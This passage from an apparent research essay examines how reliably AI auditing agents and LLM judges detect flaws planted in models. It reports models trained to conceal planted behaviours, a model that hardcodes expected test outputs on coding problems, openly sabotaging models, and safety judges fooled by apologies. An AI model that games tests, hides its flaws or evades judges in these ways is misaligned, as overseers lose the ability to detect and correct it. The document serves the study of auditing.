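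| Tool, in addition to chat | Runs that found the behaviour | Pairs of runs that agree |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 of 16 | 87.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 8 of 16 | 46.7% |
| Activation oracle (a model trained to describe activations in words) | 14 of 16 | 76.7% |
| Helper model writes the first words of the audited model's replies | 15 of 16 | 87.5% |
| Helper model writes text for the audited model to continue | 15 of 16 | 87.5% |

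Runs with chat alone were as consistent as runs with the two best tools, but they nearly always missed the behaviour. The SAE made the agent far better at finding the behaviour but much less consistent. A developer who chose a tool by how often its runs agreed could therefore have picked the worst one.

Sixteen runs also leave the detection rate very uncertain. One success in 16 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.2% to 30%, so the chance that ten more runs with chat alone would find the behaviour at least once could be anywhere from about 2% to 97%.

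An average over many flaws is even less suitable for predicting what ten runs will find. If each chat-only run had a 35.5% chance of finding any given behaviour, ten runs would find nearly 99% of the behaviours. If the chance were 71% for half of the behaviours and zero for the rest, the average would be the same, but ten runs would find only half. The real rates vary widely. Chat-only runs on four versions of one model found its habit of withholding information that might help users to harm animals in 60 of 64 runs. They found excessive deference to users in only 17 of 64.

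Changing the tools can help more than repeating the same audit. Sheshadri and colleagues also gave the agent transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor that expands written scenarios into conversations. The agent then found the deference in 41 of 64 runs, but the concern for animals in only 37. If runs were independent and had the observed detection rates, two chat-only runs would find the deference 46% of the time, while one chat-only run and one run with transcripts would find it 74% of the time. The same change would lower the detection rate for the concern for animals only from 99.6% to 97.4%.

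### False alarms that the score ignores

AuditBench measures how often the agent finds a planted behaviour, but not how often it reports one that isn't there. A run counts as a success even if nine of the agent's ten guesses are wrong. An agent that had the list of 14 behaviours could name ten at random and succeed in 71% of runs without examining the model. That is a higher success rate than the agent achieved with the best tool. Nothing suggests that the agent had the list, but the comparison shows how lenient the scoring is.

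Some guesses counted as wrong may be true, because Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove habits that Llama already had. An agent might therefore correctly report a flaw that nobody planted. Auditing the original Llama would show how often the agent reports each planted behaviour in a model that was not trained to have it. However, a report that the original model flatters users could be a false alarm or a real finding.

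To measure false alarms, researchers need models they have good reason to think are sound. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) included two benign models alongside three trained to sabotage Anthropic. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither benign model. This is encouraging, but even a procedure that wrongly flagged half of all benign models would have a one in four chance of flagging neither of the two.

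### Why runs miss a flaw or misread it

An audit report that mentions a tool without saying how the agent used it can mislead readers. When Sheshadri and colleagues offered the agent plain text completion without the helper model, the agent left the tool unused in two thirds of runs. For many of these runs, a report could have truthfully said that the agent found nothing with text completion available, but this would not have been evidence about what text completion can find.

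In other runs, agents had good evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. One planted behaviour makes the model increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation. Petri's summaries described this, but agents took it for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. These are competing explanations of the same transcripts, and an auditor could test them by holding long conversations in which the user asks for a calm tone. A sycophantic model should become calmer, while a model with the planted behaviour should still become more enthusiastic.

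Another model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that only returns the answers the tests expect. An SAE found features closely related to this flaw, for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agents still asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the flaw.

Tools can also produce false leads. One tool steers the model in a direction meant to make it more honest. The steered models often admitted to misconduct they hadn't committed, and the agents spent their time investigating it. With this tool, the success rate fell from 35.5% to 22.3%.

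False leads are especially harmful when several runs share them. Sheshadri and colleagues ran Petri on each model in advance and saved 50 transcripts for the agent to consult. Half of the runs that read the summaries tested ideas from them, such as self-preservation, which agents with chat alone almost never raised. They also questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone. If ten audits start from the same misleading transcript, their agreement adds little to the evidence in that transcript, because the audits are not independent.

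### Auditors that agree on a wrong verdict

Many audits use language models to judge single pieces of behaviour. *CUAAudit* (Sumyk and Kosovan, 2026) compared five models as judges of whether an agent operating a computer had completed its task. The judges saw only the instruction and a final screenshot. Three established benchmarks supplied the correct verdicts. Accuracy ranged from 0.66 to 0.91, and Cohen's kappa between pairs of judges ranged from 0.54 to 0.76.

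The results for the two most accurate judges, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, show how often judges can agree and both be wrong. There are only two possible verdicts, so judges who agree are either both right or both wrong, and we can calculate how often each happens from their accuracies and their rate of agreement. For the last three columns of the table, we converted kappa into a rate of agreement by assuming that each judge marks about half the tasks as complete.

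| Benchmark | Accuracy of the two judges | Kappa | Both wrong | Both wrong if errors were unrelated | Share of agreed verdicts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| macOSWorld | 0.91 and 0.89 | 0.76 | 4% | 1% | 5% |
| OSWorld | 0.77 and 0.79 | 0.71 | 15% | 5% | 17% |
| Windows Agent Arena | 0.71 and 0.75 | 0.66 | 19% | 7% | 22% |

Kappa is only slightly lower for the Windows tasks than for the macOS tasks, but the share of agreed verdicts that are wrong is more than four times as high. The judges also make the same mistakes much more often than they would if their errors were unrelated. Both judges date from 2024, and newer models may be more accurate, but the arithmetic applies to any pair of judges.

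Sumyk and Kosovan recommend treating disagreement among judges as a sign that a task is ambiguous or that the screenshot leaves out something important. That is sensible, but missing evidence can also produce agreement. If a program displays "file saved" after failing to write the file, every judge who sees only the screen will probably say the task is complete.

Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, asked newer models to judge whether solutions to hard science problems reached the right answer by a shortcut, such as guessing a formula and checking that it fits. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 agreed on 92.5% of 300 sampled solutions (kappa 0.81). A panel of these two models and GPT-5.2 then decided by majority vote, with no model judging its own work. The panel missed 39% of the shortcuts that experts with doctorates identified, and wrongly flagged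 17% of the solutions those experts judged sound.

Majority voting was only slightly better than the best single judge. On the solutions used to develop the panel, the panel's kappa with the experts was 0.547, compared with 0.529 for Gemini alone. Replacing Claude with a weaker model reduced the panel's kappa to 0.464 or less. Voting helps most when judges make different mistakes, and Ren and colleagues conclude that the remaining errors did not differ between judges in this way.

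They traced many errors of an earlier, single judge to its checking whether a solution looked like a rigorous derivation, while the experts checked whether the model had done the essential work. One solution stated that an exhaustive check had shown 987,643 to be prime, but the number equals 23² × 1867. An expert did the arithmetic and rejected the solution's claim, but the judge accepted it. A second judge that also relied on the wording would have accepted it too, so dividing 987,643 by 23 would have been a more useful check than adding that judge.

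The experts can also be wrong. Only one expert labelled each solution, some cases were borderline, and about 3% of the problems were faulty. In two cases, the judge raised a false alarm because the model had trouble solving a faulty problem.

Some disagreement between the judges came from different standards, not noise. GPT-5.2 interpreted instructions meant to make the standard stricter as allowing it to flag more, so it flagged 46.4% of the sample, compared with about 26% for each of the other two. Running GPT-5.2 again would not close this gap. The judges need a more precise definition of a shortcut, just as analysts who use different settings need to agree on what they are measuring.

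Chehbouni and colleagues describe other weaknesses that judges may share. Adding an apology to a harmful text can lead judges to classify it as harmless, and in one study small changes to harmful outputs led safety judges to misclassify them up to 100% of the time. If ten auditing agents use judges with the same weakness, all ten can approve the same harmful model. Language models also tend to favour text from models in their own family. Their explanations often sound plausible even when the verdict is wrong, so a reader may not notice the error.

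Ren and colleagues' data show that it can be hard to tell whether a model favours its own solutions. GPT-5.2 flagged 35.3% of its own solutions and 41.9% of the others. This could reflect leniency, but its solutions may also have contained fewer shortcuts, since the other two judges also flagged a smaller share of them (21.6%) than of the whole sample.

### What planted flaws leave unknown

The detection rate for a planted flaw depends heavily on how researchers planted it. Sheshadri and colleagues trained some models on documents that described the flawed behaviour and others on conversations that demonstrated it. According to their summary of the work, before any training in concealment, the models trained on documents confessed to the behaviour on about 51% of test prompts, and those trained on conversations on about 9%. The strongest concealment training lowered both rates to 2% or less.

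Across all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained on documents with weaker concealment training, but in 22.2% on models trained on conversations with stronger concealment training. In the second group, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points over chat alone. Both groups had the same 14 behaviours, so the differences came from the training. Nobody knows which kind of training, if any, produces flaws as hard to find as those that arise naturally.

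Planted flaws may be unusually easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that the narrow training used to plant them changes a small, readable part of a model's activations, whereas a natural flaw might be spread more widely. But researchers train some models with planted flaws specifically to conceal them, and many natural flaws may appear in ordinary conversations. Treutlein and colleagues' saboteur models had no training in concealment, so the result applies only to models that sabotage openly.

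Auditors also have no list of a model's natural flaws to check their findings against, so they can't count the flaws they miss. They can roughly estimate that number from the overlap between two independent audits. Suppose one audit of a real model confirms eight flaws and another confirms six, including four that the first also found. The second audit found half of the first one's flaws. If it also found half of all the flaws, there are 12 in total. The two audits found ten different flaws between them, so about two remain.

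This estimate assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find. If both audits miss the same difficult flaws, the overlap will be high and the estimate too low. In the extreme case, two audits that rely on the same weak tool could find the same eight flaws. The formula would then give zero remaining flaws, no matter how many the tool can't detect.
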